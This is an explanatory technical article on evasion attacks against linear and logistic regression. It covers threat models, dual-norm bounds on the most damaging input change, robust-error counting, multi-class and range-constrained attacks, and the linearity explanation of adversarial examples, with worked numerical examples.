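# Adversarial attacks on linear and logistic regression when only the inputs can be changed

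## What is an attack that changes only the inputs?

Linear regression and logistic regression are statistical models that predict an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. Linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house. Logistic regression predicts which of two classes an item belongs to, such as spam or legitimate email. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a model predict wrongly. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes only the input, leaving the trained model and the true answer unchanged. For example, a spammer adds a few harmless words to a message so that a filter lets it through.

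Research on these attacks began with spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out which edits get a spam message past a standard filter with the least effort. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed how a spammer could find edits that take little effort by sending test messages. The wider machine learning community took notice only from 2014, when researchers fooled image-recognition networks with changes that people could hardly see. Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, trace this history and object to dating the field from 2014.

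### The two models

Both models start from a list of features, which are numerical or yes/no entries that describe the input. For a house these might be floor area and age. A spam filter often has one feature per word, equal to 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. Write x for the features, w for the weights (the coefficients that training attaches to the features) and b for the intercept, a constant. The score is the weighted sum

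score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

In linear regression, the score is the prediction. Training picks the w and b that minimise the sum of the squared losses, (y − score)², where y is the true value, over the training examples.

Logistic regression turns the score s into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at s = 0. The two classes are labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and σ(s) is the probability of +1. With the usual threshold of one half, the model predicts +1 whenever the score is positive. Raising or lowering the threshold is equivalent to shifting b.

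The margin is the score multiplied by the true label. It is positive when the classification is right and negative when it is wrong. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. It is close to zero for a large positive margin and grows steadily as the margin falls below zero. An attacker can therefore raise the loss only by lowering the margin.

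Suppose a spam filter labels spam as +1, has an intercept of −1, and gives "pills" a weight of 2.7, "offer" 0.8, "meeting" −1.8 and "regards" −1.2. A spam message contains "pills" and "offer".

| Edit to the message | Score (and margin) | Probability of spam | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Add "meeting" | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Add "meeting" and "regards" | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
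| Delete "pills" | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Delete "pills", add "meeting" | −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

Other methods produce a model of the same form. Lowd and Meek count both naive Bayes and maximum entropy models, another name for logistic regression, as linear classifiers. Naive Bayes estimates how much more common each word is in spam than in legitimate mail and adds up the logarithms of those ratios. The training method determines the weights, but an attacker who faces a finished model needs only w and b, so results about naive Bayes filters are relevant to logistic regression.

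### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and Roli give a general threat model with these three parts, and it applies to linear models unchanged.

A spammer wants the filter to pass spam as legitimate. Biggio and Roli class this as an integrity violation, because the system still works normally for everyone else. They contrast it with an availability violation, in which the attacker makes the system useless to its legitimate users. When a model has more than two classes, and so more than one possible wrong answer, it also matters whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer or will accept any.

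Linear regression has no classes, so the attacker must aim for a direction or a size of error. Somebody selling a house wants a higher estimate. A saboteur who wants the largest squared error should push the prediction further in the direction it is already wrong. If the model predicts 310,000 for a house worth 300,000, and the saboteur can move the prediction by 20,000 either way, pushing it up gives an error of 30,000, while pushing it down gives an error of 10,000.

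The adversary in Dalvi and colleagues' model alters only malicious items. This suits spam, since the senders of ordinary email have no reason to disguise it as advertising. Later research more often reports the robust error, which is the error rate when an attacker changes every input, of both classes, in the worst way the rules allow. That figure is pessimistic for a spam filter because it assumes that ordinary email is altered too.

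An attacker may know some or all of four things: the training data, the list of features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all four. Dalvi and colleagues assumed this much knowledge, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. They are right about most spammers, but Biggio and Roli point out that the white-box case is still useful because it shows the worst that could happen to the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker learns about the model only by observing its answers. Even then, Biggio and Roli argue, no attacker starts out knowing nothing. For example, inserting code that never runs won't fool a malware detector that watches programs run, so the attacker must at least find out what kind of features the detector uses.

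The attacker's capability covers which features can change, in which direction and by how much. Some limits depend on the application. A malware writer can add instructions that do nothing but cannot delete the harmful ones, so a feature that counts instructions can only increase. Other limits keep each feature within a range, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel value. A range of zero width prevents a feature from changing.

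On top of these comes an overall limit, the budget, written ε. Let δ be the list of changes, so that the model receives x + δ in place of x. A norm reduces δ to a single number that measures its size. For the change δ = (3, −4, 0):

- the ℓ2 norm, or straight-line length, is 5;
- the ℓ∞ norm, or largest single change, is 4; and
- the ℓ1 norm, or sum of absolute changes, is 7.

The budget then requires the norm of δ to be at most ε. The choice of norm strongly affects the form of the attack. A limit on the largest single change lets the attacker alter every feature a little, while a limit on the sum of the absolute changes favours large changes to a few features.

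### Why the label stays fixed

If a sender adds a paragraph about a meeting to an advertisement for pills, the message is still an advertisement for pills. The label describes the item and the sender's purpose, and rewording changes neither. In Dalvi and colleagues' definitions, the adversary replaces x with an altered version A(x), but the classifier's reward still depends on the original class y. Without this convention, an attack would be hard to define, because a changed prediction on a changed input might be correct.

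The convention is only reasonable if something limits the editing. If a spammer removes every mention of the product, the email passes the filter but can no longer sell the product, and one may doubt whether it is still spam. Dalvi and colleagues limit the editing by assigning a cost to every edit. The spammer stops when the edits would cost more than getting through is worth. Lowd and Meek measure cost from a base message, the one that makes the best sales pitch, using the function Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|, where xᵃ is the base message and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name would have a high cost, and removing most other words a low one. The limit is stricter for malware, since the altered program must still do its work.

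The convention can also fail in another way, which matters especially for models that predict something about people. Suppose a lender predicts the risk of default from income and debts. If an applicant overstates their income, the feature changes but the risk does not, so this is an evasion attack. If the applicant instead finds a better-paid job that changes the feature by the same amount, the risk probably falls too, and the new prediction may well be right. Since w, b and δ are the same in both cases, whoever applies the theory has to know from outside the model that the edits don't change the true answer.

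### Most damage or least cost

The attacker's problem has two common forms. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack*, calls them the maximum loss attack and the minimum distance attack. For a two-class model they are:

- **Maximum loss:** choose δ to make the loss at x + δ as large as possible, with the norm of δ no greater than ε.
- **Minimum distance:** choose δ to make its norm as small as possible, with the margin at x + δ no greater than zero.

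For the made-up filter, the best attack depends on the attacker's goal and on how the edits are weighted. An attacker who can make two edits and wants to lower the score as much as possible deletes "pills" and adds "meeting", which lowers it to −2.0. An attacker who wants to get past the filter with the fewest edits only deletes "pills", which lowers it to −0.2. If deleting "pills" counts as 5 and every other edit counts as 1, the smallest total that gets past the filter is 2, for instance by adding "meeting" and "regards" and leaving "pills" in the message.

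Linear regression has no boundary between right and wrong predictions, so in the minimum distance form the attacker must also choose a tolerance. The attacker then looks for the smallest input change that moves the prediction by at least that much.

In a linear model, solving one form gives the answer to the other. If the features can take any value, the largest possible fall in margin is proportional to the budget, with a factor that depends on the weights and the norm (through the dual norm). If each unit of budget can lower the margin by at most 0.5, an input with a margin of 2.5 reaches the boundary at a budget of exactly 5, and any larger budget is enough to cause an error.

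Chan adds a third form, which minimises the norm of δ plus λ times the margin, and notes that all three forms have the same optimal value under suitable settings. The third form is awkward to use with a linear two-class model when the norm is unsquared, as Chan writes it. Below a critical value of λ, the best choice is δ = 0. Above it, the objective falls without limit as δ grows in the best direction. At the critical value, steps of every length in that direction do equally well, so the problem has the right optimal value but does not determine how far the attacker should move.

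Biggio and Roli argue that defenders should test a model with the attack that does the most damage within a budget. They recommend repeating the attack at increasing budgets and plotting accuracy against attack strength, which they call a security evaluation curve. The curve can show that a model which is more accurate than another on unaltered inputs is no longer more accurate once the attack is strong enough. They say minimum distance attacks offer a guarantee only against an average amount of change. For linear models, this objection applies only to averaging the distances. If a tester knows the exact minimum distance for every input, the fraction of distances within ε is the error rate at budget ε, so the tester can plot the whole curve from the distances.

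Attackers have a better reason to push an input well past the decision boundary when their knowledge of the model is incomplete. An input that only just crosses the boundary of an estimated model may not cross the real one, so an attacker with budget to spare will go further.

Dalvi and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their adversary looks for the edits with the lowest total cost that make the filter accept the message, and makes them only if that cost is less than the gain from success. When features take a limited set of values, finding those edits is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, the task of choosing items under a weight limit. Nobody knows a fast exact method for that problem. Dalvi and colleagues therefore round each feature's contribution to the score to a whole number and use a standard table-filling procedure, which finds the answer to any chosen precision, though higher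 precision takes more computation.

### Attacks on the training data

Evasion takes place after training, whereas in a poisoning attack the adversary changes the data from which the model learns. NIST, the US standards institute, lists them as separate types of attack. Poisoning is easy to confuse with evasion because it does not always involve false labels. In *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, Li, Lai and Cui (2020) study an attacker who alters the features in the training set but leaves every response y unchanged, aiming to push one chosen regression coefficient up or down. The attacker adds a matrix of rank one to the table of features, so every row shifts by some multiple of the same list of changes, and there is a limit on the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Once that limit reaches the smallest singular value of the feature table, a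 measure of how near the features are to being redundant, the attacker can drive the coefficient as far as they like, because least squares no longer has enough independent information to determine it. Li and colleagues tested the attack on 536 records of stock returns from Istanbul, with seven international indexes as the features. (They also examine an attack that adds one new data point, but there the attacker chooses the response as well.) Poisoning of this kind corrupts w, which affects every later prediction, including those for inputs that nobody has touched, while evasion leaves w and b fixed and can affect predictions only for the inputs that the attacker edits.

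## What is the most damaging change to a single input?

An attacker who adds δ to an input x changes the score from w·x + b to w·x + b + w·δ. The shift, w·δ, doesn't depend on x or b. The most damaging change is the δ within the attacker's budget that moves w·δ furthest in the harmful direction.

For example, suppose a model with three features has weights w = (3, −2, 1) and intercept b = −1. The input is x = (1, 0.5, 1), and its true label is +1. The score is 3 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the margin is also 2, and logistic regression gives the true class a probability of 0.88. The attacker wants to lower the score.

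### How far a budget can move the score

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every feature by up to ε. Changing feature i by ε moves the score by |wᵢ|ε, and changing one feature doesn't limit how much the others can change. The attacker therefore changes all of them by the full ε, lowering the features with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. The score falls by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. In the example, that norm is 6. With a budget of 0.1, the best change is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which lowers the score by 0.6, from 2 to 1.4, and the probability from 0.88 to 0.80.

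An ℓ1 constraint limits the total change across all features to ε. Changing feature i by one unit moves the score by |wᵢ|, so the attacker can do no better than changing only the feature with the largest |wᵢ|, by the full ε. This lowers the score by ε‖w‖∞, where ‖w‖∞, the ℓ∞ norm of w, is the largest |wᵢ|.

An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the attacker can lower the score by at most ε‖w‖₂, and does so by moving the input directly opposite to w, which changes each feature in proportion to its weight.

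These limits are all cases of Hölder's inequality,

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p, whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where p labels the norm that measures the change and q the norm that measures the weights. An ℓ∞ budget pairs with q = 1, an ℓ1 budget with q = ∞, and an ℓ2 budget with q = 2. The norm on the weights is the dual norm, written ‖w‖*. A budget of ε can move the score by at most ε‖w‖* in either direction.

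| Budget | Dual norm of w | Best change | Score at ε = 0.1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 6 | Every feature by ε, against the sign of its weight | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| ℓ2 | 3.74 | Every feature in proportion to its weight | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | Only the feature with the largest weight | 1.70 | 0.85 |

The rows don't rank the norms by danger, because a budget of 0.1 permits much more change under ℓ∞ than under ℓ1.

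*Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (Chan, 2020) derives the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results in two steps. It first uses an inequality to bound the damage that any attack within the budget can do, then gives a change that reaches this bound. Both steps are needed to show that the bound is the maximum.

For any p above 1, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, give a single formula. For a two-class linear model with true label y, it becomes

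δᵢ = −y ε sign(wᵢ) (|wᵢ| / ‖w‖q)^(q−1).

At q = 1 the power is zero, so the change depends only on the signs of the weights. At q = 2 the change is proportional to the weights. As p approaches 1, q grows without limit and the change concentrates on the input with the largest weight. If two weights tie for the largest, an ℓ1 attacker can split the budget between their inputs in any proportion. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) handles ties, and norms outside this family, by describing every direction that reaches the maximum.

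The formula for the most damaging change doesn't include the input x, so an attacker who wants to lower the scores of a thousand inputs can compute one change and add it to all of them. Every linear model has this weakness because a feature's weight doesn't depend on the values of the other features.

### The least change that reaches the boundary

If a budget of ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖*, the smallest budget that brings a correctly classified input to the decision boundary is

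distance = |score| / ‖w‖*.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits this result, for every p ≥ 1, to a 1997 paper by Melachrinoudis. In the example, the distance is 2/3.74 = 0.535 for ℓ2, 2/6 = 0.333 for ℓ∞ and 2/3 = 0.667 for ℓ1. The three changes are below, with the size of each in all three norms.

| Best change for | Change to x | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
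| ℓ2 | (−0.429, +0.286, −0.143) | **0.535** | 0.429 | 0.857 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.333, +0.333, −0.333) | 0.577 | **0.333** | 1.000 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.667, 0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.667 | **0.667** |

All three changes bring the score to exactly zero, and each is the smallest in its own norm. Chan (2020) remarks in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks* that the ℓ∞ direction is not "optimal" because the ℓ2 direction is the fastest, which is true only for straight-line length. An attacker who has to keep the change to each feature below 0.4 can reach the boundary with the ℓ∞ change but not with the ℓ2 change, which alters the first feature by 0.429.

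In practice, an attacker goes slightly past the boundary, because an input exactly on it may fall on either side after rounding. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which attacks neural networks by repeatedly treating them as linear, multiplies its final change by 1.02. Multiplying any of the three changes in the table by 1.02 brings the score to −0.04.

The predicted probability doesn't determine the distance. Doubling w and b doubles the score to 4 and raises the probability to 0.98, but it also doubles the dual norm, so the distances stay the same. The doubled model classifies every input as the original does and is equally easy to fool.

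### Why the logistic loss has the same optimum

Because the logistic loss rises whenever the margin falls, the change that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. In Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, this appears as a general rule for convex losses that never increase with the margin: the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss evaluated at

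margin − ε‖w‖*.

In the example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 raises the logistic loss from 0.13 to 0.22, the loss at a margin of 1.4.

The rule also covers the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which support vector machines use, but the most damaging change may not be unique because the hinge loss is zero for every margin above 1. With a budget of 0.1, the margin stays at 1.4 or more, so the loss is zero for every permitted change, including no change. The logistic loss, by contrast, increases whenever the margin falls.

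Calculus gives the same answer. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the features is −yσ(−margin)w, a multiple of w. Its direction depends only on the label, although its length varies between inputs. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack designed for neural networks, therefore finds the exact ℓ∞ optimum on a linear model.

### Linear regression

Linear regression has no boundary to cross, so the attacker tries to make the error large. Write r for the residual, the true value minus the prediction. With a budget of ε the attacker can move the prediction to any value between s − ε‖w‖* and s + ε‖w‖*, where s is the original score. The squared error is largest at whichever end of that interval is further from the true value, and there it equals

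(|r| + ε‖w‖*)².

Suppose the three-feature model is now a regression that predicts 2 when the true value is 2.5, so the squared error is 0.25. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can move the prediction by up to 0.6. The prediction is already too low, so the attacker lowers it to 1.4, which raises the squared error to 1.1² = 1.21. The change to the features is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), the same as in the classification attack.

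Ribeiro and colleagues prove the formula for any norm, and their argument extends to other convex losses. The change affects the loss only through the score, so the attacker can search an interval of possible scores instead of searching over every feature. A convex loss reaches its maximum at one end of that interval, so the attacker only has to compare the two ends. Maurya and colleagues note that both directions do equal damage when the residual is zero.

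The attacker can compare the two ends only if they know whether the true value is above or below the prediction, and often they don't. For instance, someone who tampers with the inputs to a demand forecast may not know whether the forecast would have been too high or too low. Balda and colleagues avoid this problem by having the attacker maximise the change in the output, since regression has no natural margin. For a linear model with a single output, this determines the size of the best change but not its sign, because the prediction can move equally far up or down.

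Expanding the square shows how much the missing knowledge is worth. Let a = ε‖w‖*, the furthest the prediction can move. The worst squared error is

r² + 2a|r| + a² = 0.25 + 0.60 + 0.36 = 1.21.

If the attacker guesses the wrong direction, the squared error is r² − 2a|r| + a² = 0.01, so the prediction becomes much more accurate. If the attacker chooses the direction by coin toss, the expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes, 0.61, because the middle term cancels. Choosing at random still raises the expected squared error by a², but more than half of the possible damage in this case depends on knowing the sign of the residual. An attacker with a rough idea of the true value should push the prediction away from it. For squared error, the best direction depends only on the mean of the attacker's beliefs about the true value, however uncertain they are.

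Other attackers want a particular prediction. A homeowner, for example, may need an automated valuation to reach the figure that a lender requires. Such an attacker doesn't need to know the true value. The smallest change that reaches a target t has size |t − s|/‖w‖*, and it goes in the usual best direction, with the sign chosen to move the prediction towards t. The attacker can't reach a target more than ε‖w‖* from s. To raise the example's prediction from 2 to 5, an ℓ∞ attacker needs changes of 3/6 = 0.5, which give the input (1.5, 0, 1.5). An ℓ1 attacker adds 1 to the first feature only.

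### Robust error by counting

The worst-case margin is the ordinary margin less ε‖w‖*. An attacker can therefore make the model misclassify an input exactly when

margin ≤ ε‖w‖*,

if a score of exactly zero counts as an error. To find the robust error, a tester computes the margin of every test input in the ordinary way and counts those at or below this threshold. The count includes inputs that the model already gets wrong, because their margins are negative. Nobody has to construct an attack.

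Suppose ten test inputs have margins of −0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0, 2.3, 3.0, 3.8 and 5.2 under the example's weights. The clean error is 10%, since one margin is negative. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the threshold is 0.6 and the robust error is 30%. At 0.2 the threshold is 1.2 and the error is 40%, and at 0.5 the threshold is 3.0 and the error is 80%. The tester can get the whole security evaluation curve by sorting the margins once. Changing the norm changes only the dual norm in the threshold. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.37 and a robust error of 20%.

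For linear regression, the worst-case squared error averaged over the test set equals the ordinary mean squared error, plus 2ε‖w‖* times the mean absolute error, plus (ε‖w‖*)², where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. Because the worst case has an explicit formula, a training procedure can also minimise it directly.

A failed attack on a neural network proves little, because a better attack might have succeeded. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their attack with the older fast gradient sign method on CaffeNet, an image classifier. Their attack fooled the network with an average change of 0.27% of the input's length, while the older one needed 3.5%. A tester who used only the older attack would have thought the network about thirteen times as robust as the newer attack showed it to be. This kind of mistake can't occur with a linear model when the only constraint is a limit on the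 norm of the change.

### More than two classes

Logistic regression extends to several classes by giving each class k its own weights wₖ and intercept bₖ. The model computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest. Between any two classes there is a flat boundary where their scores are equal, and the difference between the two scores is itself a linear function with weights w_c − w_j. The distance from an input of class c to its boundary with class j is therefore

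(score of c − score of j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖*.

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer computes this distance for every other class and takes the smallest. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove that for a broad family of classifiers, no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. For linear classifiers, that size equals the smallest distance, so the guarantee is exact.

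The class with the nearest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest score. Suppose class A has the example's weights and intercept, so its score is 2. Class B scores zero for every input, and class C has weights (2, −2, 1) and an intercept of −1, which give it the second-highest score, 1. A and C differ only in the weight of the first feature, and only by 1, so that feature must change by 1 to close the gap between their scores. The distance to C's boundary is therefore 1 in every norm. The distances to B's boundary are the same as in the original example, 0.535 in the L2 norm, 0.333 in the L∞ norm and 0.667 in the L1 norm, so a smaller change is enough to reach B despite its lower score.

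Forcing one particular wrong answer is harder, because that class must beat every other class at once. Suppose the attacker wants C. The nearest point on the boundary between A and C is (0, 0.5, 1), reached by lowering the first feature by 1. There A and C both score −1, and B wins with a score of 0. The attacker must also raise C's score to at least 0, and the smallest additional change, measured in ℓ1, is to lower the second feature by 0.5. The total change is then 1.5 instead of 1. The pairwise distance is therefore only a lower bound for a targeted attack. Finding the exact minimum means solving a small optimisation problem with one constraint for each other class, which is a linear program when the change is measured in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. Chan also warns that an attacker who moves too far past a boundary can end up in a third class.

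With several classes, the maximum loss attack is also no longer equivalent to the minimum distance attack. The multi-class logistic loss is ln(1 + Σ e^(score of k − score of c)), summed over all the wrong classes k, so it depends on several margins together. The change that raises this sum most may be a compromise between the directions that favor different wrong classes, and it needn't point to the nearest boundary. The loss is still convex, so its maximum lies at a corner of the permitted region. An ℓ1 budget with d features has only 2d corners, so the attacker can try them all. An ℓ∞ budget has 2^d, which is too many to try when d is large. The robust error is still easy to compute under both budgets, because it depends only on whether any wrong class's score can reach the correct class's score.

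### Features with a fixed range

When features have a fixed range, an attacker can compute the best unrestricted change and then clip it, moving any feature that has left its range back to the nearest limit. For a maximum loss attack under an ℓ∞ budget, this gives the best allowed change, because the budget limits each feature separately, so changing one feature less doesn't allow a larger change to another. Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, clipping leaves part of the budget unused. In a minimum distance attack, clipping can fail under all three norms because the clipped change may not reach the boundary.

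Suppose the first feature in the example must stay between 0.7 and 1, and the other two between 0 and 1. The attacker can then lower the first feature by at most 0.3.

| Norm | Score after clipping the unrestricted change | Best change within the ranges | Its size | Unrestricted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.10 | (−0.300, +0.367, −0.367) | 0.367 | 0.333 |
| ℓ2 | 0.39 | (−0.300, +0.440, −0.220) | 0.576 | 0.535 |
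| ℓ1 | 1.10 | (−0.300, +0.500, −0.100) | 0.900 | 0.667 |

All three clipped changes leave the score positive, so the attack appears to have failed. In each norm, a slightly larger change succeeds.

Croce and Hein (2021) prove in *Mind the Box* that a simple procedure is optimal for a given ℓ1 budget. The attacker changes the feature with the largest weight until it reaches the end of its range, then moves to the next largest, and continues until the budget is used up. In the example, the first feature falls by 0.9, the second falls by 1.0, and the third changes by the remaining 0.1. The change is therefore less concentrated than it would be without the range limits. For features whose starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Croce and Hein calculate that the best change with a budget of ε alters more than 2ε features on average, over a reasonable range of budgets. At the budget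 of 12 that they use for small colour images, that means more than 24 of the 3,072 values. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) adds a cap on each single change to the ℓ1 limit and the range. The same procedure still works on a linear model, except that the attacker moves on when a feature reaches its cap or the end of its range, whichever comes first.

This procedure also solves the yes/no case when every edit uses the same amount of the budget. Each edit flips a feature between 0 and 1, so a budget of two allows two full flips. For the earlier spam filter, the procedure again deletes "pills" and adds "meeting". The knapsack problem that Dalvi and colleagues faced arises only when some edits use more of the budget than others.

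For ℓ2, the best change is still a clipped step against w, but the attacker must recompute the step's length. *FairRARI* (2026), a paper on ranking the nodes of a network, restates the theorem from Beck (2017) that gives this step. The attacker subtracts λw from the input, clips the result, and chooses λ so that the clipped point lies on the boundary. In the example, λ is 2/14 = 0.143 without clipping. Once the first feature stops at 0.7, the other two must change more, and λ rises to 0.22. Hein and Andriushchenko show that an attacker can solve the problem exactly for all three norms in about the time it takes to sort the features.

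Clipping has nevertheless been common in attacks on neural networks, which use these linear solutions as their basic step. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that DeepFool finds the nearest point on the boundary and then clips, and they replace this with the exact solution. In their 2021 paper, they prove that enforcing first the budget and then the range prevents ℓ1 attacks from reaching some permitted inputs. Enforcing both limits together made the attacks stronger in almost all of their comparisons on two image classifiers.

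Sometimes no change within the features' allowed ranges can move an input across the boundary. Moving every feature to whichever end of its range lowers the score most, ignoring the budget, gives the lowest possible score. In the example, this gives (0.7, 1, 0) and a score of −0.9, so the boundary can be reached. If the third feature were fixed at 1 and the second could rise only to 0.6, the lowest possible score would be 0.9, and no attack could succeed. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses a test of this kind to rule out boundaries before measuring the distance to them.

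Fixed ranges also complicate the calculation of robust error. How far each feature can move varies from input to input, so the attacker can lower some margins further than others. The tester can still calculate robust error exactly, but has to find the largest possible fall in margin for each input and compare it with that input's margin, rather than use one threshold for all of them. Using ε‖w‖* for every input ignores the ranges, so it may overstate the robust error but never understates it. Relying on clipped attacks can understate it, because some inputs may survive the clipped attack but fail against the best one.

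## Why can many small changes overturn a confident prediction?

An ℓ∞ attacker can move the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and every feature the model uses adds to that sum. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this fact to explain why changes too small to notice can alter a prediction. If a model has n weights with an average absolute size of m, the attack moves the score by εmn, so the effect grows in proportion to n even though no feature changes by more than ε.

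Suppose an image classifier has 784 input pixels, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and an image has a margin of 3, which gives its true class a probability of 0.95. If the attacker changes every pixel by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the margin falls by 0.05 × 0.1 × 784 = 3.92 to −0.92, and the probability of the true class falls to 0.28. With only ten such pixels, the same change per pixel would lower the margin by 0.05.

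Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should ignore any change to a pixel smaller than 1/255 of the full range, because an ordinary digital image stores pixels in steps of that size. A linear model can't do this, because it adds up all the tiny changes. Its score responds to whatever pattern matches its weights, even when other patterns in the image are far stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this effect to steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking data.

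### The experiment on handwritten digits

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes the input by

δ = ε sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

Each feature moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In two-class logistic regression, no other change within that limit raises the loss more, because the gradient keeps the same direction however far the input moves. For a neural network, this attack only approximates the worst case, since the gradient describes the loss only close to the original input.

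Goodfellow and colleagues tested the sign method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 pixel images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered images and 99% with ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a softmax classifier, which is logistic regression with several classes, had an error rate of 99.9% on all ten digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The sign method isn't always the best attack when there are more than two classes, so 99.9% is a lower bound on the softmax classifier's true robust error at that ε.

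A change of 0.25 is visible. It is a quarter of the range from black to white, and about 64 times the 1/255 step in the argument about precision. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by noting that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate a shift of 0.25 either way, and that people can still read the altered digits. It is fair to expect this of a digit classifier, but the experiment then supports a weaker claim than the argument does. It shows that the model fails on images people read easily, not that it fails on changes too fine for a camera to record.

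### Random noise does much less damage

If each feature instead moves up or down by ε, independently and with equal probability, the effects on the score mostly cancel. The shift in the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂, whereas the attack shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁. When all n weights have the same absolute size, the attack's shift is √n times the standard deviation, or 28 times for 784 pixels. In the example above, random changes typically move the score by 0.14, so overturning the margin of 3 by chance would take a shift of 21 standard deviations. About half of all random changes increase the margin.

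The factor is smaller when the weights are unequal. For the earlier weights (3, −2, 1), it is 6/3.74 = 1.60, slightly below the value of √3 = 1.73 for three equal weights. For a model that uses only one feature, it is 1.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a similar result for changes measured by ℓ2 length. They asked how long a random change can be before more than a small fraction of directions, such as 1%, alter the prediction. For a linear classifier, that length exceeds the shortest successful attack by a factor proportional to √n. They also scaled images of 4s and 5s to a length of 1 and trained a linear support vector machine to tell them apart, with a test error of 7.0%. The shortest successful change averaged 0.08 in length, while random changes needed a length of 0.97, about 12 times as much.

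A short calculation gives the same figure. In 784 dimensions, the part of a random change that lies along w is typically 1/28 of the change's total length, and 1% of draws from a normal distribution exceed 2.33 standard deviations, so the predicted ratio is 28/2.33, or about 12. A tester who adds random noise to the inputs and sees few new errors has therefore learned little about deliberate attacks. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the comparison to other kinds of noise, including noise that affects only a few features and the rounding of pixel values.

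### Does the signal grow as well?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument ignores how the original score w·x changes when features are added. If the new pixels have the same kinds of values and weights as the old ones, the score also grows in proportion to n, so the attack stays the same size relative to the score. The 784-pixel example left out this growth because it kept the margin at 3 when comparing 784 pixels with ten.

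They tested the objection by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of features by 51. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation and added a little random noise to both sets. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the test images took changes with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing these lengths by the square root of the number of pixels gives a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.164 and 0.155, so the large images were about as hard to attack as the small ones.

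The objection is correct. The product εmn indicates vulnerability only when compared with the margin, and adding features can raise both. But enlarging an image mostly repeats existing information, and features that add new, weak evidence behave differently.

Suppose each of n features averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1, and the model gives every feature the same weight m. The average margin is mnμ, and shifting every feature by ε toward the other class lowers it by εmn. An average input therefore reaches the boundary at ε = μ, regardless of the number of features, as Tanay and Griffin argue. But the noise in the score grows only as √n, so with more features the model can reach the same accuracy from a smaller μ. A clean error of 2.3% requires μ = 2/√n.

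| Number of features | Clean error | Change per feature for 50% error | Change per feature for 97.7% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With 10,000 features, changing each feature by one twenty-fifth of its natural noise is enough to reverse nearly every prediction. The part of the linear explanation that still holds is that having many features allows a model to be accurate while relying on very weak evidence from each one, although it doesn't force the model to do so.

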